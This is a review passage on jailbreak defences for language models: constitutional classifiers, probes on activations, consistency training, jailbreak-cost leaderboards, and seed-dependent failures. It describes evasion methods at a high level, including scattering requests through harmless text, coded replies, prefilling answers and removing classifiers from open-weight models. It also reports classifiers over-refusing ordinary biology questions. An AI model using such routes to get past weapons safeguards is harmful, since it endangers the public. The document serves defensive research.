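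*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution is a written set of rules about what to allow and block that the developers use to generate training examples. The previous system had an input classifier and an output classifier that worked separately. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, and past the output classifier by having the model reply in coded language.

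These tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The large gap between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce capability less.

An exchange classifier can connect a coded reply to the request that explains it, but it took 50% more computation than the previous system. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe on the chat model's activations does the first check and passes on about 5.5%. The probe adds almost no computation because the chat model has already computed the activations.

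The people testing each system tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's:

| System | Computation, compared with the previous system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
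|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This includes correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals is lower. An earlier published version refused 0.38%.

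The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This estimate assumes the queries are independent, but a tester's attempts build on each other. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

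Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the two-classifier system's bounty programme didn't find one either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The probe makes the final system less independent of the chat model than an ordinary classifier would, because an attack that changes the model's activations could also mislead the probe. The role-play study is somewhat reassuring, since its wrappers left most of the harm signal at the request intact even when the model complied. It is less clear how well the probe would work on long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, but they cut the text to 20,000 tokens, much shorter than the longest many-shot and filler attacks.

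### What each defence fixes

The table compares the defences by the attacks they stop, the costs that researchers measured, and whether anyone tested them with attacks that adapt to the defence:

| Defence | Where it helps | Measured cost | Adaptive attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training | Many-shot attacks need more shots | Not reported | No |
| Training on many-shot attacks, with role markers removed | Attacks of up to 48 shots | Less popular style in long chats | Only invented role markers |
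| Safety example at the end | Many-shot attacks and attacks over several turns | Up to 0.7 points on ability tests, 0.05 seconds | None aimed at the example |
| On-policy consistency training | Roles and scenarios | Up to 22 points on ability tests | Yes, by a model trained against each target |
| Constitutional classifiers | Any type of attack, but only on certain weapons | 0.05% of traffic refused, some extra computation | Yes, by people for 1,736 hours |

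On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the two forms of consistency training looked almost equally good, with attack success rates of 0–4% for one and 0–1% for the other. The trained attacker raised the first rate to as much as 17% but hardly changed the second. A defence tested only against fixed attacks could have a similar undiscovered weakness.

A developer can use several of these defences at once, since they act at different stages. Training on safety reasoning could also help, though most versions make the model refuse some harmless requests. A classifier suits the few topics where one detailed answer could do great harm, because it can block the answer even after the model has begun to comply. It won't block insults or ordinary scams unless the developer trains it to, so the model's own refusals still matter for most requests.

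### How well current models resist

The best-protected commercial models are now hard to jailbreak on the most dangerous topics, but others are not. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The headline figures cover jailbreaking in general, so they don't show how much added context contributed.

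Fable 5 also shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is secure. Soon after its launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A different technique led to US export controls. The model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one known technique, and an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

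Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which should make such disputes easier to settle. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is the developer's own assessment, and it does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

The same system card says that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses as a precaution, though fewer than when Fable 5 launched. These refusals fall mostly on particular users, so the refusal rate can be low across all traffic but high for biologists. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that far too wide a range of biology questions gets diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8.

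Models with downloadable weights are harder to protect, because whoever runs the model decides whether to run a classifier beside it. An attacker can leave out the classifier, undo the safety training, or write the start of the model's answer. In FAR.AI's tests, writing the start of the answer could get harmful help from Kimi K3.1 Pro on almost every request. In the on-policy study, the trained attacker succeeded on 94–100% of requests against the three small open models without extra training. Developers can still improve the model's own refusals before release, which protects people who use it through a service that controls the prompt.

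A good test result may not carry over to the next version of a model, even if the developer changes only the random seed used in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models on 25 mixtures of data, repeating each mixture with different random seeds. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks. When two models shared the same initial training and differed only in the seed for safety training, their failure rates had a correlation of 0.984. When the initial training also used a different seed, the correlation fell to 0.811, close to the 0.779 for models trained on different data.

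Pairs of models from different initial training runs had the same most effective attack, out of 91 templates, only 27% of the time. The models had 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less. Still, a developer who blocks the most effective attacks on one model can't assume they will also be the most effective on its successor.
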